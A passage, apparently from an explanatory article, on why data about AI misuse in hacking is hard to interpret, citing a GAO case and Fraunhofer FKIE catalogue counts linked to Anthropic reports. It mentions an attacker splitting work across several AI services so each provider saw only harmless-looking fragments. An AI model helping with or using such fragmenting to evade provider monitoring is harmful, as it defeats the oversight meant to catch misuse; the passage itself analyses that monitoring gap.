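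Legal duties to report incidents should eventually improve the data, but a provider can report only what it sees, which is how customers use its own models. The attacker in the GAO's February case used several AI services, so each provider could have seen a fragment that looked harmless. If an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, no provider can see how it is used.

Even a company's own published cases are hard to compare over time. A malware catalogue run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE links one labelled group to Anthropic's November 2025 report and 37 to Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. The first report covered a single campaign and the second covered misuse in general, so the counts are not evidence of a 37-fold increase in hacking. A company that hires more investigators will also find more cases, even if its customers' behaviour doesn't change.
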